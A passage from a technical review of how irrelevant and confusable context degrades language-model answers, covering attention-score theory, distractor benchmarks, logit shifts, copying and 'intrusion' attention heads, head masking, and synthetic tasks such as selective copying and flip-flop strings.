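One such token has as much weight as 2,981 ordinary distractors. An attention head that matches "the castle of Stannis" is likely to give a high score to a sentence about someone else's castle and a low score to a pseudo-word. A few hard negatives, like that sentence, can therefore do more harm than a long stretch of meaningless text.

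Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, prove a limit on accuracy based on the highest distractor score. Their theorem assumes that the distractor scores are independent and normal with mean zero, and that the relevant token's score never exceeds γ. It also assumes that the model is right with a probability of at most a_0 whenever the relevant token's weight falls below a threshold ρ. With N distractors and a softmax temperature of τ,

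accuracy ≤ a_0 + (1 − a_0) Φ(b/σ)^N, where b = γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here Φ(b/σ) is the probability that one distractor scores below b. A single distractor scoring b or higher pushes the relevant token's weight down to ρ or lower, so the weight stays above ρ only if all N distractors score below b. To keep the accuracy limit from falling as N grows, γ has to rise at least as fast as σ√(2 ln N), which is roughly the highest of N normal scores.

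With γ = 8, σ = 2, τ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a_0 = 0, the theorem limits accuracy to at most 97% for 1,000 distractors and 4% for 100,000. The 97% limit is loose because the theorem accounts only for the highest-scoring distractor and leaves out the combined weight of the others. In the example above, 1,000 such distractors cut the relevant token's weight to about 29%, below the 50% threshold.

The researchers also measured attention in two open models with a secret code placed among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences. They added up the attention on each sentence, took the logarithm and standardised the result. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the highest value averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96. With exactly normal values, the highest would average 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51, so the most attended filler sentences stood out more than a normal distribution predicts. The measured averages are closer to √(2 ln N), where N is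 the number of filler sentences, which gives 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04, but this formula overstates the maximum for so few sentences. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, statistical tests clearly rejected a normal distribution, yet the model gave the right code in all 30 trials, so filler can draw unusually high attention without changing the answer.

### Three hundred records, four kinds of distractor

Ghaffari and colleagues tested whether confusable text does more harm than other text of the same length. They put 300 short records into each prompt, about 20,000 tokens in total. One record contained the answer to a question about a fictional character, such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" The other 299 were of one of four kinds, padded with neutral words to keep the prompts similar in length.

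| Content of the other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue notes about unrelated objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other kinds of fact about the same fictional world | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same fact about other characters, in the same wording | 88.9% | 96.7% | about 85% |
| The same fact about characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% | about 89% |

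The only statistically significant drop is Claude's loss of 11.1 points when the records shared the wording of the correct one (95% interval 2.8 to 22.2), and it comes from four wrong answers out of 36. Rate limits and timeouts left only 155 of Claude's 240 planned answers, and the service running Gemma rejected 96% of the prompts. If the service failed more often on difficult prompts, the remaining answers would overstate the models' accuracy.

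All three models did best with unrelated or loosely related records, which fits the idea that distractors do more harm when they compete with the evidence. The results for shared surnames are more surprising, since Robert Baratheon should be easier to confuse with Stannis Baratheon than with a character who has a completely different name. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name was enough to tell the records apart. But they did not directly test the difference between the last two rows, which amounts to a handful of answers.

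In the most important test of irrelevant tokens (first row), GPT-4.1 answered all 60 questions correctly with 299 unrelated notes in the prompt, so its true error rate in this condition is probably below 5%. However, the task is easy, and the models may have known some of the answers from the novels.

A further experiment with Gemma-3-4B-IT tested the effect of contradictory sentences rather than irrelevant ones. The prompt contained a secret code and 50 other sentences, some of which were decoys that repeated the wording of the correct statement with a different number. Accuracy fell much more sharply than in the other experiments, from 100% without decoys to 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. However, nothing in the prompt showed which number was correct. A careful reader who picked one at random would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time with one, two and five decoys, and with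 15 trials per condition, the model's results are compatible with these rates. When the decoys used a different label, such as "backup code", the model made no errors.

### Extra sentences in arithmetic problems

GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known test with meaningful distractors. It starts from 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of several prompting methods had solved. The researchers used templates to add one sentence before the final question, such as "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day" in a problem about fairground tickets. They checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the answers.

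With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 variants. Its accuracy depended on how closely the added sentence was connected to the problem:

| Feature of the added sentence | Closer to the problem | Further from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Person mentioned (relative or neighbour of a character, or a stranger) | 68.3% | 76.6% |
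| Size of the number (similar or very different) | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The models often used the number in the added sentence in their calculations. In one problem, a bar of soap lasts two months, and the added sentence says that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. One solution had the main character buying soap every 10 months. School problems rarely include unused information, so trying to use every number is often a reasonable strategy.

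Only 6% of the original problems were solved in all of their variants. This is a strict criterion, since the sample contained an average of 40 variants per problem. Even if each variant independently had only a 2% chance of causing an error, more than half of the problems would have at least one error.

The way GSM-IC's problems were selected also affects its average. The model had solved 95% of them without a distractor, so its accuracy could rise by at most 5 points but could fall much further. On MMLU-Pro, where models had more room to improve, gains from pseudo-words offset much of the loss. This difference in baseline may explain part of the contrast between GSM-IC's large average loss and the small average changes for pseudo-words.

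GSM-DC goes further by controlling the number of distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, represent each problem as a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the arrows show which quantities determine others. A program generates the problems in three steps:

1. Draw a graph and choose a path of calculations that leads to the answer.
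2. Add quantities that the answer does not require, some of them computed from quantities on the path.
3. Turn every quantity into a sentence about the number of shops in some district, and mix the sentences.

On five-step GSM-DC problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to 15 reduced Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy counts a solution only if every equation is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. Final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high, but all arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5, so a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right.

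Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as proportional to a power of the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that the exponent grows from about 0.11 in two-step problems to 0.49 in five-step problems. The step accuracies don't support the 0.49 figure. The error rate in five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. With an exponent of 0.49, it would have risen by a factor of 3.8, to far above 100%.

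Each distractor in GSM-DC also makes the prompt longer, and the experiment had no control with unrelated sentences of the same length. The added quantities are in the same format as the useful ones, so the model has to work out the structure of the problem to identify the sentences it can ignore, whereas it can identify random tokens from the text alone.

### Random documents and hard negatives on the same questions

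NoisyBench, a benchmark from January 2026, lets researchers compare unrelated prose with hard negatives. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took 2,766 questions and tasks from 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave each one to seven models in four versions: alone, with random documents, with random conversations between users and chatbots, and with a hard negative. Where a dataset had no hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long, plausible texts on the topic that were not supposed to change or reveal the answer. Most of the distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, and the random conversations were the longest.

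The most striking result is an 80.6% drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. It comes from the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = 11 / (1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + … + 1/x_11)

A single score near zero pulls this mean down sharply. The model's score on a task that simulates customer service for a shop fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%. Ordinary means for four of the models are:

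| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random conversations | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Hard negatives lowered all four models' scores the most, but random documents still lowered them by 6 to 12 points. These drops may understate the harm to individual answers because, for many of the datasets, the benchmark counts a question as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. A model whose success rate per attempt fell from 90% to 30% would still be credited with solving the question 94% of the time.

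On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 93.0 to 33.7, while random documents lowered them to 90.0 and 87.0. Lee and colleagues cite the larger drops as evidence for one of the paper's main claims, that random text can make a model misaligned, although their own results table lists those scores under hard negatives. Random documents made Gemini-2.5-Pro safer in one respect, raising its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, from 38% without a distractor to 49%.

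On GPQA, random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 78.2 to 75.3, hard negatives lowered it to 73.2, and random conversations lowered it to 65.9. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words lowered the same model's accuracy on GPQA by 2.1 points, about as much as the random documents did. The two experiments used different reasoning settings and scoring rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

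Lee and colleagues separated the effect of content from that of length by mixing kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. Mixtures did more harm than any single kind, and the combination of all three did the most. They also sorted pairs of questions and distractors by similarity. As the distractor became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning became longer, whereas the Shakespeare extracts in the previous section made reasoning shorter. Models apparently use extra reasoning to check text that looks useful, but not text that is obviously unrelated. However, similarity may not explain the whole effect, because the most similar pairs are probably mostly hard negatives, which also differ from the random texts in style and origin.

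### Related text and random tokens cause different errors

Related text can offer a model something to use in place of the evidence. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly a passage does this. They ask a model to answer a question from a single passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of an irrelevant passage p on question q is

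DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A passage's distraction score ranges from 0, if the model always rejects it, to 1, if it always leads the model to answer. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's son is likely to score high because it gives a birth date for someone named Lincoln. Irrelevant passages that a search system ranked higher were also more distracting. When the prompt also included the correct passage, distractors with higher scores lowered accuracy more.

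The passages' scores correlated strongly across seven models from three families. With pseudo-words, the affected questions had almost nothing in common between models. The first result compares passages and the second compares questions, but together they suggest two different kinds of failure. A wrong date is a plausible answer for almost any model, whereas a string such as "grfogdm" provides nothing to copy or calculate with, so its effect depends on the details of each model.

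The large losses on GSM-IC, GSM-DC and NoisyBench's hard negatives therefore can't serve as estimates of the effect of random tokens. Much of the harm comes from errors that random tokens could not cause, or would very rarely cause, such as adding a neighbour's 8 kilometres to a number of tickets. A model that rejects every misleading passage could also still change its answers when the prompt begins with pseudo-words. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier work in which related passages lowered the quality of answers and random ones did not. If that work compared only averages, it could have missed changes in individual answers that cancelled out.

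## How irrelevant tokens change the answer inside a transformer

A distractor can change an answer only by changing the logits from which the model picks each token. The logit shift of a token t is its logit with the distractor d in the prompt minus its logit without it:

Δ_t = u_t(x, d) − u_t(x)

The distractor therefore multiplies the odds of the gold token g against a competing token c by exp(Δ_g − Δ_c).

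A distractor can cause an error in two ways. It can raise the score of a token it contains until that token overtakes the gold token, as when "Asia" in the prompt leads a model to put Greece in Asia. It can also lower the gold token's score relative to a competing token that isn't in the distractor. Experiments have found both effects, which seem to involve different attention heads.

### One random word

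Niu and colleagues measured both shifts with questions about 15 kinds of fact, such as capital cities, currencies and the colours of fruit. In five models, they put one random word before each question and recorded the logits of that word and the gold token.

| Model | Shift of the random word | Shift of the gold token | Probability of the random word | Probability of the gold token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
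| GPT-2 XL | +1.4 | −0.4 | 0.02% → 0.23% | 18% → 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | +1.9 | −2.2 | 0.04% → 0.55% | 40% → 32% |
| Llama-2-13B | +3.9 | −1.1 | 0.04% → 0.97% | 32% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.0 | −1.2 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +4.3 | −1.0 | 0.004% → 0.36% | 27% → 24% |

Although its probability rose 10- to 100-fold, the random word seldom became the answer because its logit started too far below the gold token's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the initial gap averaged 13.5. The random word's logit rose by 4.0 on average and the gold token's fell by 1.2, leaving a gap of 8.3. With these average shifts, a word would have to start within about 5.2 logits of the gold token to overtake it. "Asia" may start that close when the question asks for a continent, but "promotion" starts much further behind when the question asks for a colour.

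Across the five models, the gold token also lost 6 to 16 times as much probability as the random word gained. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the gold token lost about 5 percentage points and the random word gained 0.3. Most of the lost probability therefore went to tokens outside the distractor, so copying cannot be the main reason for the loss.

A fall in the gold token's logit can overstate the harm, because the logits of competing tokens may fall too. On questions about the colour inside a fruit, the gold token's logit in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 1.0, but its average probability rose from 12% to 14%.

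In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word lowered the gold token's logit about as much on average as an unrelated fact did (1.17 versus 1.23). The running example is therefore not typical of this model, because "Calculator." did much less damage there than the sentences about computers.

### Copying in larger models

Larger models copy random words more strongly. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the measurement with seven models from Cerebras-GPT, an older open-weight family with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the shift of the distractor's token:

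E(N) = a · N^b

where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was +0.217 for random words and −0.330 for false statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich." According to these fits, a model with ten times as many parameters copies random words 1.65 times as strongly and false answers about half as strongly.

| | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of a random word | +0.82 | +1.97 |
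| Gold token's lead over the random word, without distractor | 6.27 | 10.42 |
| Gold token's lead over the random word, with distractor | 5.54 | 8.24 |
| Shift of a false answer | +9.69 | +2.30 |
| Gold token's lead over the false answer, with the false statement | −5.53 | +1.03 |

The shift for random words rose less regularly than a power law suggests. It hardly changed between 111 million and 590 million parameters, doubled by 2.7 billion, and then grew slowly. But the trends for random words and false answers also ran in opposite directions in Pythia, another open-weight family. Between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the shift rose from 1.68 to 2.78 for random words and fell from 4.85 to 2.06 for false answers.

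*Better and Worse with Scale* concludes that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. The random word does shift their logits more, but it is not more likely to become their answer. With the random word in the prompt, the gold token's logit was 8.24 higher than the random word's in the largest Cerebras-GPT model and 5.54 higher in the smallest. The largest model copied more, but its gold token had a much larger lead before the random word was added.

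#### Whole sentences instead of single tokens

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict this trend, since they found that copying becomes weaker as models grow. They put a sentence c of L tokens before a question q and measured how much more likely the model became to repeat the whole sentence as its response:

E = (1/L) Σ_i [log p(c_i | c, q, c_<i) − log p(c_i | q, c_<i)]

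where c_<i stands for the tokens of the repeated sentence before token i. With opinion statements as the added sentences, this score fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 3.35 in the 32-billion version. The other three families they tested at several sizes showed the same trend.

The two papers measure different things. Liu and Chu used only meaningful sentences, so their results don't show how random words affect the answer. Their measure also includes a different kind of copying, called induction, in which an earlier sequence A B makes B more likely after a second A. When the model has already repeated "Paris is part of", those words match the start of the earlier sentence and make "France" more likely as the next token, but a random word before a question provides no such match.

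The sentence-level score also has an upper limit, the model's average loss on the sentence without the distractor, −log p(c_i | q, c_<i), because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. Larger models usually predict ordinary sentences better, so their limit is lower. Some of the fall from 3.91 to 3.35 may therefore reflect better prediction instead of weaker copying.

For false statements, the sentence-level score rose slightly with model size, while the token-level shift fell. The sentence-level score averages over all the tokens, but in a sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France", only "France" is false. Measuring how much random words shift the logits at the first answer token in the newer model families would show whether the trend in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia still holds.

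### The heads that copy

To find the attention heads behind the copying, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch that could set its output to zero. They then used gradient descent to find a small set of heads whose removal would raise the gold token's logit relative to the distractor's. The loss had two parts:

(distractor logit − gold logit) + λ · (penalty for the number of heads removed)

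The search selected 30 to 110 heads (2.9% to 10.7% of the total), depending on the kind of fact. It selected 36 for capital cities. A sentence about another country's capital normally raised that capital's logit by 4.2, but by only 0.1 with the 36 heads switched off. The gold token ranked first on average with or without the heads, so the experiment shows a change in copying, not in the top answer. Removing the heads lowered the model's scores on simple tests of spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 percentage points.

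The search rewards any change that favours the gold token, not only a reduction in copying. With the selected heads off and the distractor present, the gold token's lead was 13.2 logits, compared with 10.8 in the intact model without a distractor. The selected heads also vary between runs. When Niu and colleagues ran the search five times for capital cities, two runs shared on average about 43% of the heads that either had selected, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance.

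Because different kinds of fact produced different sets of heads, Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a large shared component. They ran the search on 19 kinds of relation separately and on a mixture of them all, keeping 80 heads each time. The mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with each separate set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 appeared in at least one separate set, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets would cover about 63 of them.

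Zheng and Shi measured recovery as the increase in the gold token's lead when the heads were turned off, divided by the loss the distractor caused. The mixed set had a recovery of 1.46, slightly above the average of 1.40 for sets found on the exact relation. A value above 1 means the lead grew by more than the distractor had reduced it, as in the experiment by Niu and colleagues. Heads that the separate searches rarely selected had a recovery of 0.08, and random heads were near zero or negative.

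Liu and Chu also identified shared heads, which made up between 2% and 4% of all heads in each of six models. Switching them off cut sentence-level copying by nearly half, from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Accuracy improved less. A true but irrelevant fact had lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it to 64.5%, less than a quarter of the loss.

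All three groups tested the effect of removing heads with sentences. Whether the same heads also copy random words is plausible but untested.

### How the correct answer loses support

*The Intrusion Pathway* examines the other route to error, the gold token's loss of support. Kukreja and colleagues tested five base models with two kinds of distractor, an unrelated fact and a Wikipedia paragraph. They measured changes in the gold token's logit and in its lead over the strongest competitor:

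| Model | Logit, unrelated fact | Lead, unrelated fact | Logit, paragraph | Lead, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The lead is a better guide than the gold logit to whether the answer will change. With an unrelated fact in the prompt, Llama's gold logit fell by 1.45 but its lead shrank by only 0.28, so the strongest competitor's logit must have fallen nearly as much. The unrelated fact increased Qwen's lead. The paragraph reduced the lead considerably in all five models.

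#### From the distractor to the answer position

Kukreja and colleagues then traced how the model processed the distractor. The feedforward networks add associated information to a word's vector, so the vector for "Germany" comes to support words connected with Germany. An irrelevant prefix barely changed this process. The networks also added associated information to the distractor's words, so the vector for "Computers" came to support words connected with computers.

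Some attention heads then carry the distractor's words to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. To check that these heads copy the identity of a word, the researchers replaced the content that a head received from one position while keeping its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word. When the researchers removed the cue for induction, these heads kept 7% to 26% of their copying effect, while typical induction heads kept at most 4%. The researchers use the term "parroting" for the copying that doesn't need the cue.

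Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to likely answers. For a question about a capital, they attend strongly to a city in a sentence about capitals. They gave unrelated filler only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a matching sentence. Even so, the gold token lost support when the filler was present.

Blocking the copying did not restore that support. Preventing eight copying heads from attending to an irrelevant prefix changed the gold token's logit by 0.01 or less in four models, except in Qwen, where it fell by 0.011. In Pythia, the logit rose by 0.105.

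Replacing activations had a much larger effect. The researchers ran each question without the distractor and saved the outputs of the attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the answer position. Substituting these outputs when they ran the question again with the distractor restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in every model except Qwen. In Qwen, the substitution removed most of the gain from the unrelated fact but did not reliably reverse the loss from the paragraph.

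Preventing the same middle-layer heads from attending to the distractor raised the gold token's logit by at most 0.17, so their outputs had changed mostly for some other reason, presumably because earlier layers had already altered the vectors they work with. Substituting clean outputs is not a practical remedy either, because it requires a second run without the distractor and removed 33% to 87% of the benefit when the prefix contained the correct answer.

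#### Intrusion heads

To narrow the search to individual heads, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head h by

s(h) = average of a_h · max(0, G_h without distractor − G_h with distractor)

Here a_h is the share of the head's attention from the answer position to the distractor, and G_h is the head's direct contribution to the gold token's logit. A head scores high if it attends to the distractor and supports the correct answer less than before. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

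They split each head's output o_h into a part P_h, which comes from the distractor, and a part U_h, which comes from all other positions. The table shows how an unrelated fact changed the combined support from twenty of these heads, chosen to exclude heads that help the model use evidence:

| Model | Support for gold token, total | From the distractor's positions | Support for distractor's words, total | From the distractor's positions |
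|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The distractor's positions contributed much of the extra support for its own words but almost none of the lost support for the gold token, "Berlin". The heads received less support for "Berlin" from the question, rather than a vector from "Computers" that opposes it.

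Attention dilution is a possible explanation that fits Llama and Mistral poorly. In these models, the distractor took 9% to 10% of the heads' attention, nearly all of it from the marker that opens the prompt and hardly any from the words that name the relation, such as "capital". The largest loss of support came from the answer position itself, whose vector earlier layers had already changed. This fits the finding that a distractor does similar damage when it comes after the question, where it cannot change the question's vectors. In GPT-2 XL, most of the loss came from the subject and the relation.

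Copying does not seem to cause this loss indirectly either. When the researchers removed the copying heads' influence on what the intrusion heads attend to, the log-probability of the gold token changed by at most 0.005.

In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 copying heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because two random sets of these sizes would have no overlap about half the time. The heads' locations are better evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 copying heads.

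### Masking about ten heads

The intrusion heads suggest a simpler intervention, which does not need a second run. A mask stops selected heads from attending to the distractor from the answer position. The softmax then distributes their attention over the remaining positions, which multiplies each remaining weight by 1 / (1 − a_h). If the head's inputs stay the same, its output changes by

o_h(masked) − o_h = −P_h + (a_h / (1 − a_h)) · U_h

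The mask therefore removes the distractor's contribution and increases the contributions of the other tokens. In a head that gave the distractor 20% of its attention, the other contributions grow by 25%.

Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten heads per model on simple factual questions, left out heads that retrieve useful evidence, and applied the mask to four other tasks. Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that an intervention restores:

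| Task | About ten heads masked | Top twenty heads masked | Clean vector substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The last column shows recovery when the whole vector at the answer position is replaced with one from a run without the distractor, at every step of the answer. Recovery close to 100% is unsurprising because the replacement happens near the end of the computation. In Llama, it happens around layer 30 of 32, when the replacement vector already contains most of what determines the next token.

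Masking about ten heads greatly improved accuracy in some conditions but not in others. With eight irrelevant passages added to HotpotQA questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four passages, the mask made no difference to Llama and lowered Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 46%. With two irrelevant abstracts in PubMedQA, the mask did not improve accuracy for three of the four models.

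The 57% average may also be unreliable. A more detailed table in the same paper gives a mean recovery of 45.3% for PubMedQA, not 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. Every unmasked accuracy on HotpotQA and PubMedQA is a multiple of 2%, as expected with 50 questions, but many of the masked accuracies are not. The masked runs may therefore have used a different number of questions, and some of the difference in accuracy could come from the questions rather than the masking.

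On the factual questions used to find the heads, the mask had almost no effect. In Llama it raised the gold token's logit by 0.009 with a short distractor and 0.015 with a long one, less than 1% of the losses in the earlier table. Kukreja and colleagues do not explain why the mask had so little effect here but recovered half the lost accuracy in another setting. Errors can accumulate over a long answer, and related distractors may attract more attention, but the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

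#### Evidence from random tokens

Little of the evidence in *The Intrusion Pathway* concerns random tokens, although the abstract mentions them. One such token, "Calculator.", appears in the running example and in the list of prompt types. The researchers used unrelated sentences and paragraphs to find the intrusion heads and to trace the loss of support. The 57% figure comes from four tasks with distractors from the same field as the question, such as extra quantities in an arithmetic problem or other medical abstracts. Many of these are hard negatives, so the figure doesn't estimate how much a mask would help against random tokens.

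One control compared irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of exactly the same number of tokens. The heads still promoted the distractor's words more with the irrelevant prefixes than with filler, but much of the difference in support for the gold token disappeared. Much of the loss of support may therefore come from having any text before the question, even meaningless text.

### Pseudo-words that match no answer

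Copying cannot explain why pseudo-words change answers if none of their tokens belongs to a possible answer. Suppose that copying raises only the logits of fragments such as "grf". This adds to the total in the softmax and lowers the probability of every other token by the same factor. For two possible answers a and b,

p(a) / p(b) = exp(u_a − u_b)

stays exactly the same. The fragments could take over if their logits rose far enough, but the model would then produce a fragment, not a different answer. Copying of this kind also cannot make a correct answer more likely.

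Zhang and colleagues' results do not fit that pattern. With pseudo-words in the prompt, models gave ordinary wrong answers, such as "Napoli" instead of "Liverpool", and many questions became easier. The accuracy of gemini-3.1-fl on GPQA rose by 8.5 points. On the MMLU-Pro questions where gpt-5.4 improved, 37% of the errors that the pseudo-words removed were wrong calculations, and the rest were divided equally among wrong facts, wrong rules and solving the wrong problem.

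Their test of open-weight models makes the argument especially clear, because it used the probability of a single option letter from A to D, and the pseudo-words contain only lowercase letters. For gemma-4-12B-it, the average probability of the correct letter changed by −0.1 points and INS was 8.4, so gains and losses must each have averaged about 4 points over all questions. Raising the logits of lowercase fragments would only have lowered the correct letter's probability.

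The argument has two limits. Copying also makes tokens related to the copied one somewhat more likely, so a lowercase "b" might slightly favour "B". However, random strings contain all the letters about equally often, so this would not consistently favour one option. In longer answers, a fragment of the random string can match part of a word in the model's explanation and change what follows. That could explain some changes in the chat models' answers, but not changes in answers that consist of a single option letter.

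Some other process must therefore shift the logits of the possible answers by different amounts. A change in how much the question adds to each logit would be enough. A correct answer can become wrong if the gold token's logit falls more than its closest competitor's, and a wrong answer can become right if the competitor's falls more. Answers would change most easily when the leading token is only slightly ahead, which fits the finding that a model's uncertainty predicts the size of a change but not its direction.

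Attention dilution could produce such differences without any copying. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes another explanation, that meaningless tokens act mainly through the first layer by changing the attention outputs its feedforward network receives. No head-level experiment with pseudo-words supports either explanation, because the experiments that located copying heads and intrusion heads all used real words.

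## Small trained models and theorems in which irrelevance is exact

With questions in ordinary English, it is hard to be certain that a distractor carries no information, or to know how often similar text appeared in a model's training data. Small synthetic tasks avoid both problems because the experimenter writes the rule that generates every sequence and trains a model from scratch on those sequences alone. The experimenter therefore knows which tokens determine the answer and how much noise the training data contained. These experiments are less realistic, however, since each model learns a single task and its training data usually includes the noise.

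### Selective copying

In selective copying, a model reads a sequence that contains noise tokens and then repeats the other tokens in order. With n as the noise token and a bar as the separator, an example is:

5 n 2 n n 8 3 | 5 2 8 3

Adding, deleting or moving an n never changes the correct output, so the noise meets the definition of irrelevance exactly. But it does change how far back the model has to look for the token to copy. Without noise, that distance is always the same (four positions in this example), and an attention head can find the token by distance alone. With noise, the distances for the four outputs are 7, 6, 4 and 4, so the model has to keep track of its place in the sequence as well as skip the noise, and an error could come from failing at either task.

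In *Tasklets* (November 2026), Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues include this task in a benchmark of 16 synthetic tasks. Each source is 128 tokens long, and each token has a 0.3 probability of being noise, which leaves about 90 tokens to copy. They trained 24 architectures on 100,000 examples per task and tested them on 3,000 new ones. The models have roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters and mostly two layers.

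In a related task, noisy recall, the model reads pairs of keys and values, then answers 32 queries, each for the value of a key. Distractor tokens from a separate vocabulary appear between pairs and between a key and its value. In "4 a 6 b 7 2", for example, the value of 4 is 6 and the value of 7 is 2.

| Family | How it uses earlier tokens | Result on recall and copying |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention (transformers) | Looks back at every earlier token | Strong on both, best on recall |
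| Delta-rule linear recurrent networks | Keep a table of fixed size and overwrite the old value of a key | Some come close to attention |
| Diagonal linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba | Keep a memory of fixed size whose contents fade | Most struggle |
| Nonlinear recurrent networks, such as the LSTM | Keep a state of fixed size that learned gates update | Weak |

This ranking combines noisy and noise-free versions of the tasks, so it does not rank the families by how well they ignore noise. The recurrent networks may well skip the noise correctly and then run out of memory. If the 90 tokens can be any of the benchmark's 292 symbols, they contain up to about 730 bits. The LSTM has to hold them in 64 numbers per layer, and Zuhri and colleagues deliberately made all the memories smaller than the sequences.

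The scoring is strict for copying because an example counts as correct only if every output token is right. A task counts as solved at 90% accuracy, which requires about 99.9% accuracy per token when there are 90 tokens to copy and errors are independent. However, the model sees the correct earlier outputs when it predicts the next one, so one mistake does not spread to later tokens.

### Flip-flop strings

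A task that requires remembering only one bit shows more clearly whether a model can ignore tokens. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* introduced such a task in 2023. A flip-flop string consists of pairs, each with an instruction and a bit. The instruction w writes the bit to memory, i means that the bit should be ignored, and r reads the memory, so the bit after it has to match the most recent write:

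w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1 i 0 r 1

The experiment scored only the bits that follow r. The ignored bits are irrelevant by rule, but they use the same two symbols as the answer, so in this respect they are more like hard negatives than pseudo-words.

The training strings were 512 tokens long, with 80% ignore instructions and 10% each of writes and reads. The researchers then tested the models on sparse strings, with 98% ignore instructions, and on dense strings, with only 10%. This change matters more than the percentages suggest. A model can find the stored bit in the latest pair that is not an ignore pair, because earlier reads repeat it. Away from the start of a string, the number of ignored pairs that separate a read from that pair follows directly from the percentages:

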